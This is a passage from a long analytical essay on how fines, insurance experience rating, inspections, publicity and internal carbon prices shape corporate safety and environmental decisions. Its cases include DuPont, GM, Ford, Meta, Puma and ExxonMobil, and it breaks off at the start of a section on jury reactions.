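DuPont's directors are an example of the turnover Hopkins had in mind. Edward Jefferson, the chief executive in 1984, left that job in 1986. Critical news coverage of PFOA began only in 2003, and Shapira and Zingales found that by then the people responsible in the 1980s had died, retired or escaped blame in the press. Executives who worried about their own reputations had little to fear from a scandal 19 years away.

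The argument applies much less to ordinary injuries. If a warehouse has several back injuries a year, the same manager who refuses to buy lifting equipment will see the sick leave and the higher insurance premiums. A company can therefore find that preventing sprains and cuts saves money, and wrongly conclude that its managers have the same reason to prevent explosions.

Hopkins's argument is also about incentives, which managers don't always follow. Some would never risk workers' lives for a bonus, and some stay at one plant for decades. A board could withhold part of a manager's pay for several years, although few boards would wait the 33 years that passed at DuPont.

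### When it is right to refuse

Economists object that tolerating a danger isn't always a failure. Money spent on a very expensive safeguard could often save more lives elsewhere. For example, the US car safety regulator, NHTSA, estimated that a tougher standard for fuel systems in rear-end crashes would save 23 lives a year once every vehicle met it. At $14.2 million per life, that benefit is worth about $327 million a year, or roughly $20 per vehicle if Americans buy 16 million new ones annually. By this measure, the standard would be worth adopting if it added $10 to the price of a car, but not if it added $100.

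Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, accepts this kind of reasoning but argues that companies have priced lives too low and should use the value of a statistical life, then $9.1 million in US transportation policy. He also thinks companies need more risk analysis, and blames the lack of it for GM's failure to deal with a faulty ignition switch that led to a large recall in 2014.

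GM's ignition switch could turn off a moving car and disable its airbags. Jalopnik reports that at least 13 people died, 2.3 million cars were recalled, and a 57-cent part could have prevented the problem. Putting that part in all of those cars at the factory would have cost about $1.3 million. Thirteen deaths come to $2.6 million even at the $200,000 per death that Ivey used in 1973, and to $118 million at Viscusi's value. Almost any calculation would have favored the better part, provided that GM's engineers understood the defect early enough to make one.

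The economists' objection also supports the method in Ford's memo, though not the memo's conclusion. Ford compared costs and benefits for the whole country, which is what economists recommend. The change was worth making if preventing a death was worth more than about $690,000. The $3.6 million that Shapira and Zingales use for 1984 is roughly $1.5 million in 1973 prices, and at that value the benefits would have been about twice the cost. But Ford had little reason to choose such a high value in 1973, when the government's figure was $200,000.

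The objection doesn't apply to DuPont. The incinerator was cheap compared with the harm, and DuPont could ignore most of that harm only because other people suffered it.

It is also a poor defense of Meta. Blocking scams would cost Meta revenue, but society loses nothing when a criminal can't buy an ad. Society would bear only the $2 billion spent on the checks and the trouble they would cause honest advertisers. Lazarus (2025) reports in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* that Meta's safety staff connected its platforms to about a third of successful scams in the United States, with losses of more than $50 billion. Preventing 4% of those losses would cover the $2 billion, provided that verification stopped the scams rather than moving them to other countries or websites.

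Meta may be able to prevent much of the harm without verifying everyone. Rob Leathern, a former Meta executive who worked on the problem, told Lazarus that the company could measure how often each agency's ads break the rules and "just fire" its "worst-performing customers".

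## What fines and insurance premiums do to safety

Fines and insurance premiums can make a safety failure expensive even if managers don't expect it to be. Most of the evidence comes from workplace safety, where these charges seem to prevent some injuries. The typical reduction is under 10%, though, and part of it may come from changes in what employers report.

### When obeying the law is cheaper

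In 1968 the economist Gary Becker described deterrence as a function of the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment. *Trumping Recidivism*, a law review article on foreign bribery, still cites his model. It implies that a company interested only in profit will obey a rule if

chance of punishment × sanction > gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose a factory saves $10,000 a year by running a machine without a guard. Federal and state regulators made 75,000 safety inspections in 2016, which covered less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces under their rules, according to an early draft of *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017). With a 1% chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed $1 million for the guard to be cheaper. A $40,000 fine, which OSHA treats as large enough to announce to the press, adds only $400 a year to the factory's expected costs.

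A dangerous factory faces a higher risk than this, because complaints and serious accidents also bring inspectors. Managers may also misjudge the risk, and they respond to the risk they perceive. The condition can fail in other ways too. DuPont's penalties came decades late, and Meta expected its fines to be smaller than its revenue from scam ads.

Prosecutors often reduce a company's penalty if it reports its own violation or has a program to prevent violations. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct*, argue that these discounts can increase harm where deterrence is already weak. Suppose a violation earns $10 million and carries a 30% chance of a $40 million penalty. The expected penalty is $12 million, so the violation is unprofitable. If the company's prevention program reduces the penalty by a quarter, the expected penalty falls to $9 million and the violation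 becomes profitable. A discount for self-reporting may still be worthwhile if it leads companies to report violations that nobody would otherwise have discovered. The argument is theoretical, so it shows that discounts can increase harm but doesn't estimate how often this happens.

### How experience rating works

Insurance largely avoids the problem of low odds, because an insurer hears about every injury for which a worker claims compensation. Under experience rating, those claims raise the employer's premium. The National Council on Compensation Insurance does the calculation for most US states, and its *ABCs of Experience Rating* explains it with examples.

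1. The insurer sets a basic premium from the employer's payroll and the danger of the work. A roofing company in one example pays $63.17 for every $100 of roofers' wages and 75 cents for every $100 of office wages, or $126,865 in all.
2. NCCI estimates the claims that an average employer with the same payroll and kinds of work would have had, usually over three years.
3. It adds up the employer's actual claims for those years. In most states the first $18,000 of each claim counts in full. The rest counts at a lower weight, which is small for small employers, and anything above a cap doesn't count at all.
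4. It divides the actual claims by the expected claims, after adding the same stabilizing amount to both so that one accident can't move the result too far. An average record gives a factor of 1.00.
5. The insurer multiplies the basic premium by this factor. With a factor of 1.25, the roofing company pays $158,581, which is $31,716 more than it would with an average record.

NCCI also prints a full worksheet for a company with an average record and a premium of about $82,000 a year. The table below uses that worksheet's weights, and a cap of $250,000 per claim, to estimate how much of the cost of three sets of additional claims would be passed on to the employer. It assumes that the basic premium stays the same and that every injured worker loses time from work.

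| Additional claims in one year | Total paid by the insurer | Increase in the premium | Cost to the employer over three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten of $5,000 | $50,000 | 22% | $55,000 |
| One of $50,000 | $50,000 | 10% | $25,000 |
| One of $500,000 | $500,000 | 23% | $56,000 |

A $500,000 claim, which might follow a death, costs this employer about as much as ten minor injuries. NCCI designed the formula this way because the cost of any one accident depends largely on luck, so the number of accidents is a better guide to an employer's future claims. But the formula gives the employer little extra reason to prevent the worst accidents.

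The premium also responds slowly. An injury in 2020 first affects the premium in 2022 and stops affecting it after 2024. A manager who improves safety therefore waits more than a year for any reward, and three years without a claim would lower this company's premium by only about a third.

When calculating an employer's premium, most states count only 30% of a claim if the worker needed medical treatment but no payment for lost wages. NCCI says this gives employers less reason to hide minor injuries by paying the doctor themselves. It also means that an employer can reduce its premium either by preventing the injury or by giving the injured worker something to do the next day, so that the claim includes no lost wages.

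### Fewer injuries or fewer claims

Tompa, Cullen and McLeod (2012), in *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating*, found "moderate evidence" that experience rating works. Six studies linked its introduction to fewer injuries. Seven studies linked stronger rating, in which employers bear more of the cost of their own claims, to fewer and less severe injuries. However, researchers usually count insurance claims, which an employer can reduce without making anyone safer.

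The best evidence on this problem comes from Ontario. The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating focuses on post-injury practices, IWH study suggests* (2012) describes a study of 21,558 firms. Firms with stronger experience rating had fewer lost-time claims but more claims without lost time. They did not have fewer claims for permanent impairment, which are harder for employers to avoid by bringing an injured worker back early. They also had more denied claims and more claims that reopened after three years, when the cost no longer counted against the employer.

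Emile Tompa, who led the study, concluded that the incentive works mainly after an injury. This can be good for workers, since a suitable desk job may help someone with a bad back recover. But it can also lead employers to press injured workers to return before they are ready, and the study's data could not distinguish between the two effects.

Ontario strengthened experience rating for all firms in 2004. Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues (2013) report in *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* that claims then fell on all seven of their measures, including permanent impairments. But the declines continued existing trends, so the rule change may have contributed little to them.

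How quickly insurers adjust employers' charges seems to matter. Ontario sent employers a rebate or surcharge at the end of each year, while British Columbia adjusted its premiums gradually. The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating design differences lead to different outcomes in Ontario and B.C* (2016) describes a comparison of about 13,000 Ontario organizations with 6,600 in British Columbia. Ontario's quick adjustments were associated with larger reductions in claims, but the reductions in British Columbia lasted longer. A slow system gives employers less reason to fight claims for a quick saving, but also less reason to buy expensive equipment.

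Some employers discourage workers from claiming. In a survey of 699 injured workers in British Columbia, 54% of those who had lost at least two days of work had not filed a claim. The Institute for Work & Health's *Claim suppression study in B.C. finds under-claiming of work injury* (2021) reports that most of them had reasons other than employer pressure, such as not knowing that they could claim. It estimates that employers pressured injured workers, or offered them inducements, not to claim in 4 to 13% of cases. The survey didn't test whether experience rating caused this, but suppression on that scale could reduce claims by as much as most studies found.

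*Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) is the newest large study and comes from the bureau that runs experience rating in California. It followed 14,757 employers whose factor rose from below average to above average, by 34 percentage points on average. Their claims fell 3% more than other employers' in the first year and 8% more by the third. An employer whose factor jumps has usually just had a bad year, and its claims would probably have fallen anyway, so the study measured from a later, more normal year. It also found 17% fewer claims among employers that had just received their first rating, but that result was not statistically significant.

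Lost-time claims fell 11% by the third year, more than claims overall. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that employers prevented serious injuries in particular. But lost-time claims would also fall if employers brought injured workers back sooner, as they seem to have done in Ontario, so the California study leaves the main question open.

Its results by industry suggest that some employers care about more than the premium. Construction companies had the largest response, 15% by the third year. Some construction projects accept bids only from companies whose factor is below a set limit, so a builder with a bad rating can lose the contract. The smallest employers, which may not be able to afford better equipment, reduced their claims by only about 2%.

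### Pressure to meet earnings forecasts

Managers weigh the cost of injuries against other sums that they watch more closely. Stock analysts publish forecasts of listed companies' quarterly earnings, and investors punish companies that fall short. When eBay missed the analysts' forecast by one cent per share in late 2004, its share price fell by 22%.

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examined whether pressure to meet earnings forecasts affects safety, using OSHA injury records for 2002 to 2011 and the finances of 868 companies. It focused on companies that had met the forecast or beaten it by no more than two cents a share, because earlier research had found that such companies were more likely to have strained to meet it. Caskey and Ozel put the injury rate at these companies about 12% above that of others (*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May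 Not Mix*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* (UCLA Anderson Review) gives a range of 5 to 15%, with median rates of 4.24 injuries per 100 workers at the companies under pressure and 3.69 at the rest.

Injuries were higher where these companies had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and where output per worker had risen. Both patterns are consistent with managers saving money and hurrying workers. However, the researchers inferred pressure to meet the forecast from reported earnings, so a company that tried just as hard but missed by a cent went into the comparison group.

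The link was weaker where injuries cost the employer more. Among the companies under pressure, injury rates were 4.8% lower at workplaces in states with high workers' compensation premiums than in states with low ones. That is a little less than half of the 12%. Rates were also lower at companies that relied on government contracts, which can depend on a good safety record. Where unions were strong, rates were more than 6% lower.

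So making injuries cost employers more may protect workers when managers are short of money. But employers reported their own injuries, and they had more reason to leave some out in states where injuries cost them more. Underreporting is a less plausible explanation for the union result, because a strong union should make injuries harder to hide.

### What a visit from an inspector does

California's workplace regulator chose some of its inspections at random, which allowed researchers to measure their effect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by 9.4% after an inspection, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. These estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 2 to 18% for injuries and 8 to 51% for costs. The researchers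 found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put companies out of business.

The experiment is slightly weaker than it sounds because the researchers didn't have the list from which the state had drawn its random sample, so they had to build the comparison group themselves. The U.S. Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, therefore rates the study's evidence as moderate.

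The same three researchers then studied a federal program that chose by lottery which of 13,251 dangerous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that an inspection reduced serious injuries by about 4% over four years, or 0.8 injuries per workplace. The result fell just short of statistical significance, and it probably understates the effect, because inspectors later visited about a quarter of the workplaces that the lottery had not selected. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) later put the effect at 9%, or 2.4 serious injuries over five years, in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing better which workplaces to inspect.

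An inspection under this program cost OSHA about $3,400, which comes to between $1,400 and $4,300 for each serious injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on repairs. The inspections had about as large an effect as the 34-point increase in California's premium factor, and the federal evidence is better because inspectors visited workplaces chosen by lottery.

The *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* (2007) found strong evidence that companies have fewer injuries after they receive a penalty, but only limited or mixed evidence that the threat of inspection has any effect. A newer review of 43 studies, described in the Institute for Work & Health's *Health and safety inspections with penalties effectively reduce work injuries*, found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and that inspections without penalties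 do not.

*Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, a Cochrane review, is much more cautious. It reports that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but calls the effect of fines uncertain and the evidence low or very low in quality. This caution seems right because inspectors fine only workplaces where they find violations, and those workplaces have more room to improve than workplaces with none. Comparing fined with unfined workplaces therefore makes fines look more effective than they are. A regulator would have to choose at random which violators to fine to measure how much fines add to the effect of inspections.

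### Bad publicity

The effect of publicity is easier to separate from the effect of the fine. In 2009 OSHA began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a factory fined $41,000 lost almost the same amount as one fined $39,000, but OSHA publicized only the larger fine.

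*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff to measure how press releases affected other employers. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers. Johnson estimates that one press release deters as many violations as 210 inspections (American Economic Association, *Regulation by shaming*, 2020). The 2017 draft reported the same 73% drop but equated it to "at least 40" inspections, so the number of inspections depends heavily on how Johnson converts the drop into inspections. Serious accidents also fell, which makes it less likely that employers had only improved their paperwork.

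Employers may fear the publicity more than the fine. Johnson said company lawyers had told a former head of OSHA this, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where he worked. The school also cites a flavoring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after a press release about its violations.

Customers probably don't explain most of the effect, however. Compliance improved only where unions were strong, and Johnson thinks workers there used the news to demand safer conditions. If so, publicity works only when someone nearby cares about the violation and can penalize the employer for it, which the victims of pollution often can't do. Shapira and Zingales conclude from the DuPont case that reputation deters harm that is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not harm that is delayed, widely spread and uncertain.

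### Companies that offend again

Workplace safety violations are only a small part of corporate lawbreaking. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed research on how laws, inspections and punishments affect offenses by companies and the people who run them. A follow-up, *What works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and Rorie, 2016), combined 80 estimates from 58 studies. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only strategy that significantly deterred companies when used alone, and it did not do so consistently. New laws and punishments had no significant effect on their own. Schell-Busey and colleagues favor combining methods, as in "responsive regulation", where an agency starts with persuasion and moves to harsher measures if a company doesn't cooperate.

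Some penalties may still work. The studies covered very different offenses and often defined corporate crime differently, so averaging their results can hide the penalties that do. But the finding is evidence against the idea that a regulator can solve the problem just by raising fines.

Good Jobs First's *The High Cost of Misconduct* (2024) counts more than $1 trillion in corporate fines and settlements in the United States since 2000. Yet *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, a study in the Texas Law Review, finds that repeat offenses by listed companies have been rising. Repeat offenders are much larger than other offenders, but their fines are smaller as a share of revenue and market value. The study concludes that fines alone are unlikely to deter companies enough and suggests also penalizing guilty individuals.

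Size may explain some of this. A bank with 200,000 employees has more chances to break the law than one with 200, so it would have more repeat offenses even if its staff were equally honest. A fine's share of revenue is also an imperfect measure of deterrence, because deterrence in Becker's model depends on whether the fine exceeds the gain from that violation. And the pattern may not hold for every kind of offense. PYMNTS's *Antitrust Recidivism* (2026) argues that true reoffending is rare in US antitrust and that accounts of repeat cases often mischaracterize them.

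### When a small fine makes things worse

In Becker's model, a small fine deters less than a large one, but it never makes the offense more common. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported a case in which a fine did in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They studied ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to wait. After four weeks, six of the centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Over the next few weeks, late pickups at those centers rose to about twice their earlier number, while the four centers without a fine saw no increase.

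Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on the teacher until the fine turned the extra time into something they could buy. Or they may not have known how the center would react to repeated lateness, and then learned that the worst consequence was $3. When the centers dropped the fine 12 weeks later, lateness stayed high.

The study covered only ten day-care centers and tested a single low fine. It is good evidence that a fine can backfire, but not that fines usually do. A $100 fine would presumably have made most parents arrive on time.

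Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick tested a similar idea in a business setting in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (1999). Participants played managers in a polluting industry whose companies had agreed to reduce their emissions. Some faced a weak sanction, with a small fine and little chance of being caught, and others faced none. Those with the weak sanction were less likely to keep the agreement than those with none. They were also more likely to see the choice as a business decision and less likely to see it as an ethical one. Once people saw it as a business decision, they were more likely to keep the agreement under a strong sanction than under a weak one.

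The factories were imaginary, so the decisions caused no real pollution. Later experiments also suggest the result is an exception. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) pooled studies of games in which people can gain by letting the group down, and found that punishment generally increased cooperation.

Companies also have other reasons to respond differently from parents. A safety regulator can order an employer to fix a hazard as well as fining it, so paying the fine doesn't entitle the employer to leave the hazard in place. Companies also have lawyers who can tell them what happens to repeat offenders, while the parents in Haifa had to guess. The reviews that separate inspections ending in modest fines from other inspections found that injuries fell after the fines. Injuries should have risen if weak sanctions regularly made companies more careless,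 although the reviews' comparison is biased in favor of fines.

A small fine is most likely to do harm where people were behaving well out of a sense of duty and can now treat paying the fine as fulfilling that duty. This could apply to a plant manager who has always reported near misses voluntarily and now pays a token charge for each late report. It doesn't fit Meta well, because nothing in the company's documents suggests that it would have blocked more scam ads without the fines.

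## Charging business units for carbon and environmental damage

Many companies set an internal carbon price on their own emissions. A *shadow price* is added on paper to a project's costs when staff decide whether to approve the project. With an *internal fee*, headquarters takes money from a business unit's budget for every ton the unit emits.

Suppose a factory needs a new heating system. A heat pump costs $600,000 more than a gas boiler, but it saves $50,000 a year in energy and avoids 1,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year for 15 years. At a discount rate of 10%, the energy savings are worth about $380,000 today, so the factory should buy the boiler. A carbon price of $20 a ton raises the value of the heat pump's savings to about $532,000, which is still less than the extra $600,000 it costs. The heat pump becomes the better choice when the carbon price is above about $29 a ton.

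If the $30 is only a shadow price, the company has agreed to spend $220,000 more than it expects to get back, unless a government later taxes the carbon. If the $30 is a fee, the factory's manager also saves $30,000 a year by choosing the heat pump. The fee covers existing equipment too, so a factory that emits 5,000 tons a year pays $150,000, which gives its manager a reason to turn the heating down at night. A shadow price doesn't, because it applies only to proposed projects.

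The fee stays within the company, though, so headquarters can cancel the incentive by reimbursing the factory. The company also needs a way to measure what it is charging for. A factory can calculate its emissions from its fuel bills, but an AI developer that wanted to charge its product teams for risk would have no comparable measure.

### What companies charge

*Integrating Climate Into Corporate Finance* (Lyu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,024 listed companies that reported to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data, between 2014 and 2021. Companies used an internal carbon price in about a quarter of the yearly records. The average price was $49.34 a ton, and the median was $28.56, slightly too low to justify the heat pump.

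Shadow prices were the most common type, with a median of $33. The median was $20 to $22 for fees and for internal trading, in which business units buy and sell permits to emit. Companies may choose lower prices when their managers have to pay them. But different companies use different types, so differences between their businesses could also explain the gap.

A high carbon price may apply to very little of what a company does. Volkswagen reported a price of about $500 a ton, but only for new cars sold in Europe, where it faces penalties if its fleet emits too much. That price would not affect how it heats a factory. Ford's price of about $32 a ton matched the price in the European Union's carbon market and covered its European plants, so it would narrowly favor the heat pump.

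Both carmakers based their prices on what governments charge rather than on the damage a ton of carbon does. Other companies may do the same. After the Trump administration announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, American companies became less likely to use an internal carbon price than similar companies elsewhere. The announcement changed the chance that companies would have to pay for a ton of carbon without changing the damage it does. The evidence is mixed, because Lyu and colleagues found no clear response to a stricter British climate law in 2019 or to a new Canadian carbon charge.

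### Yale's experiment

Yale University tested an internal carbon charge on its campus. The six-month pilot began in December 2015 and used four models in 20 buildings, according to Yale Alumni Magazine. Kenneth Gillingham, Stefano Carattini and Daniel Esty described it in *Lessons from First Campus Carbon-Pricing Scheme* (2017).

The carbon price was $40 a ton. Some buildings only received reports of what their emissions would cost. Others gained or lost money depending on whether they met a target for reducing emissions, or on how their reductions compared with the university's average. The remaining buildings paid the charge and got part of it back to spend on saving energy.

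Comparing buildings with the average keeps the payments small. Suppose a building normally emits 1,000 tons and the campus as a whole cuts its emissions by 3%. If the building cuts 5%, it has saved 20 tons more than average and receives $800. If it cuts only 1%, it pays $800. A charge on all of its emissions would cost it about $40,000, which its managers would resist much harder. Under either system, the building gains about $40 for each extra ton it saves.

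Gillingham, Carattini and Esty concluded that pricing reduced energy use. But the experiment was small, with an average of five buildings per model and only one winter and spring of data. A single laboratory that closed for repairs could noticeably change its group's result, so the pilot can't reliably show which model works best.

Casey Pickett, who directed the program, called the pilot a success because it had shown that a carbon charge was politically and administratively feasible. The pilot supports that claim better than it supports the claim that the charge cut emissions. Yale then extended the charge to 259 buildings, which accounted for nearly 70% of its buildings' energy use. This left few similar buildings without the charge for comparison. Yale could have measured the effect much more precisely by adding buildings gradually in random order.

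### Whether companies with a carbon price emit less

Lyu and colleagues found that direct emissions grew more slowly over the next two years at companies with an internal carbon price than at companies without one. They found no significant difference in total emissions or in emissions per dollar of revenue. Among the companies with a price, those with a higher one had lower emissions per dollar of revenue a year later but higher total emissions, which can happen when revenue grows faster than emissions.

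Other studies report larger effects. Lyu and colleagues cite research on American companies in which adopters' emissions fell by 13.5% per employee and 15.7% relative to revenue. *Is internal carbon pricing an agent of change in the green transition?* followed 57 companies from 2009 to 2021 and also found that emissions fell after adoption. But it gives the fall in total emissions as "2.677 times". Emissions can't fall by more than 100%, so the direction of that result is more credible than its size.

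The main problem is that companies already planning to cut emissions are more likely to adopt a carbon price. In Lyu and colleagues' data, companies with better environmental ratings were more likely to adopt one. Companies that had set a "science-based target", a goal to cut emissions in line with climate research, were about 14 percentage points more likely to do so.

Suppose companies with such targets cut emissions by 4% a year and others by 1%, with or without an internal price. If most adopters have targets, their emissions will fall faster even though the price has no effect. Researchers can compare companies in the same country and industry and adjust for their past emissions, as Lyu and colleagues did, but they can't directly observe how determined a company's leaders are to cut emissions. The 57-company study found larger reductions at companies that were also committed to renewable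 energy and other ways of cutting carbon. These commitments may make the price more effective, or they may be the cause of the reductions.

A price that changes decisions should sometimes lead a company to give up some profit. Lyu and colleagues found that adoption lowered profitability by about 3% of its average level. In a smaller American sample, adopters also shifted investment away from their most profitable divisions. The researchers take this as a sign that the price influences decisions.

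Their results are open to doubt because the level of the carbon price made no difference to profits, although a price of $100 a ton should rule out many more profitable projects than a price of $10. The companies that adopted a price may partly have been ones that were spending money on climate measures anyway. The researchers also had data on each division's profits and investment but not its emissions, so they couldn't check whether money moved from dirty divisions to cleaner ones. An earlier study of 132 multinational companies even found that profits rose with an internal carbon price.

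### Accounts of a company's total damage

A carbon price covers only greenhouse gases. In 2011 the sportswear company Puma tried to price nearly all of its environmental damage, in what it called an environmental profit and loss account. PUMA (2011) announced a total of €145 million, with €94 million for greenhouse gases and water use and €51 million for land use, air pollution and waste. For comparison, the company's net earnings in 2010 were about €202 million.

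The account was most useful for showing where the damage occurred. According to the trade publication SGB, Puma's own offices, shops, warehouses and logistics caused only €8 million of it, while its suppliers caused €137 million, or about 94% of the total. Much of the suppliers' share came from the start of the supply chain. In the first results, which Puma published in May 2011, growing and harvesting raw materials such as cotton, leather and rubber accounted for 52% of the cost of water use.

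The €145 million didn't reduce Puma's net earnings, because the company didn't pay it to anyone. Puma told the German broadcaster DW that the account was "a kind of risk management" for future purchasing. That makes sense if water becomes scarce or governments start to tax pollution, since suppliers would then raise their prices. But a buyer choosing between two fabrics had no financial reason to pick the cleaner one unless Puma charged the buyer's budget for the difference in environmental damage.

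Puma applied the method to individual products in its *Business and Sustainability Report* for 2012, calculating that a pair of its biodegradable sneakers did €2.95 of environmental damage, compared with €4.29 for an ordinary pair. It dropped the biodegradable range a couple of years later because too few people bought it. The calculation may have helped Puma design a cleaner shoe, but customers had little reason to care about the €1.34 difference in damage because they didn't pay for it.

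The reporting lasted longer. Puma's parent company, PPR, promised in 2011 to produce an account for the whole group by 2015. PPR, which renamed itself Kering and owns luxury brands such as Gucci, did so and kept publishing accounts. It also set a target of cutting its environmental damage relative to sales by 40% between 2015 and 2025. The target was a real decision based on the account, but it limits harm only weakly. If a company sells the same number of handbags at twice the price, its damage per euro of sales halves while its total damage stays the same.

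In 2019, researchers at Harvard Business School began the Impact-Weighted Accounts project, which used published data to estimate companies' environmental damage in dollars without the companies requesting it. Of 1,694 companies that were profitable in 2018, about 15% had estimated damage greater than their profit before interest, taxes and depreciation. The International Foundation for Valuing Impacts, a nonprofit, later took over developing standards for such accounts.

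Investors can use these figures to compare companies, but the figures don't show whether any manager changed a decision because of them. The companies that could learn the most from them may also have the most to fear from publishing them. Puma could publish its €145 million without suggesting that its business was worthless to society, while a coal company might find that its damage was several times its profit.

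### ExxonMobil's two carbon costs

In 2019, ExxonMobil went on trial in New York over whether it used the carbon price it published. Investors had asked the oil company in 2013 how it was preparing for stricter climate policy. In two reports the next year, it said it used a "proxy cost" of carbon, which would reach about $80 a ton in developed countries by 2040. New York's attorney general sued, arguing that the company had misled investors because it used much lower costs to evaluate its own projects.

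ExxonMobil had two sets of figures. One team used the proxy cost to forecast world demand for oil and gas. Another estimated "greenhouse gas costs", the company's term for what governments would charge for emissions from particular projects. These estimates were generally lower than the proxy cost, and planners could replace them with local figures.

In Alberta, Canada, where the company extracts oil from tar-like sands, planners used the existing local charge and assumed that it would never rise. The New York Attorney General's post-trial brief, filed in *Exxon Mobil Corp. v. Healey* (2019), put the charge at less than $5 a ton. At that rate, a project that emits a million tons a year would owe less than $5 million in 2040, compared with $80 million at the published figure. According to the brief, the company had first tried to apply rising costs to the oil sands, found that this produced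 "massive GHG costs", and switched to an "alternate methodology".

Justice Barry Ostrager (2019) ruled for the company in *People v Exxon Mobil Corp*, which he stressed was "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case." He found that Exxon had described the proxy cost and the greenhouse gas costs as separate, and had said it applied the greenhouse gas costs "where appropriate". Alberta taxed only part of a project's emissions, so the local figure could be more accurate than a general one. The state produced no investor who claimed to have been misled, and Exxon's share price didn't rise when the reports came out.

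The judgment therefore doesn't mean that ExxonMobil charged its projects $80 a ton. The company argued that the proxy cost affected projects indirectly, by lowering its forecast of demand and therefore the oil price it expected. Ostrager accepted this, and the effect is real in principle. But a lower expected oil price makes clean and dirty projects less attractive in the same way, so it gives engineers no reason to choose the design with lower emissions. The effect may also have been small. The New York Attorney General pointed out that ExxonMobil's former planning manager couldn't identify a specific link between the proxy cost and the oil prices the company assumed.

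The two sides also disagreed about an internal presentation from May 2014. According to its notes, the new reports had "implied" that the company used the published figure to evaluate investments. The presentation included a recommendation to raise the internal costs to match. The company did so the next month, but only for developed countries from 2030 onward. Ostrager accepted the witnesses' explanation that the company expected those countries to adopt carbon taxes by then, and noted that staff had discussed the change for years. Even so, the notes suggest that at least one person at the company thought readers could confuse the two figures.

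The assumption that Alberta's charge would never rise is harder to defend, since the company was telling investors it expected climate policy to become stricter. Ostrager answered that any error would show up in the company's future financial statements. That protects investors from false accounts, but by then the company may already have built the project.

The higher figure might not have changed many decisions anyway. An expert for the state put the proxy cost into 27 of the company's financial models, and the projects still earned an average return of 12.7% a year. Ostrager gave the analysis no weight, partly because the expert had misunderstood some of the models and at least 19 of them weren't used for investment decisions. The result is still plausible, because a very profitable oil field can remain profitable after paying a carbon price that would easily decide a close choice like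 the one between the boiler and the heat pump.

Newer disclosure rules may make such disputes easier to settle. Lyu and colleagues note that an international accounting standard, in force since January 2024, requires companies to disclose their internal carbon price and whether and how they apply it to decisions. A company following the standard would find it harder to publish an $80 figure without explaining that its project planners use a different one.

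## How courts and regulators treat a written safety calculation

ExxonMobil won its case because the judge had to decide only whether its carbon figures had misled investors. A company is at greater legal risk when it has written down what a safer design would cost, rejected that design, and is then sued by an injured customer before an American jury. British law expects companies to weigh the cost of a safety measure against the risk, but requires them to favor safety.

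### The verdict against General Motors

On Christmas Eve 1993, a drunk driver going 70 miles an hour hit the back of a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. The Malibu's fuel tank exploded and burned Patricia Anderson, her four children and a friend. In July 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded the six $107 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages.

The Seattle Times' *$4.9 Billion Awarded In Exploding Gas Tank Case* (1999) describes Edward Ivey's 1973 memo as central to the verdict. The victims' lawyers argued that GM had refused to spend $8.59 per car on a safer design. GM said Ivey's analysis had no bearing on how it designed fuel tanks, according to WSWS (1999), a socialist news site.

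For years juries rarely saw the memo, partly because Ivey testified that he didn't know its purpose. That changed after lawyers for other victims obtained the notes of his interview with GM's lawyers. GM had tried to withhold the notes as a confidential communication with its lawyers, so involving lawyers may not keep such material out of court.

According to Viscusi, the jury based the size of the award on GM's advertising spending and profits, not on the number of deaths, so the memo doesn't explain the amount. The judge had also barred GM from telling jurors that the other driver was drunk and from presenting the Malibu's safety record. But the jurors did object to GM's reasoning. One told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

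Six weeks later the judge cut the punitive damages to $1.09 billion, but he did not accept GM's defense. Just Auto reports that, in his view, GM had chosen the tank's position for profit and "to the disregard of public safety." The Los Angeles Times' *GM Files Appeal of $1.2-Billion Verdict, Calling Trial Unfair* reports that the victims offered to accept $300 million if GM recalled similar cars. GM refused and appealed, then settled for an undisclosed amount.

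Ford also avoided paying much of what juries awarded against it. In the best-known Pinto case, a court reduced the punitive damages from $125 million to $3.5 million. In a case about a Ford seat belt, the company's own calculation had counted against it with the jury, but a Texas appeals court threw out the punitive damages because the government regulator had found such parts acceptable in its own calculation.

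### Whether jurors punish the calculation

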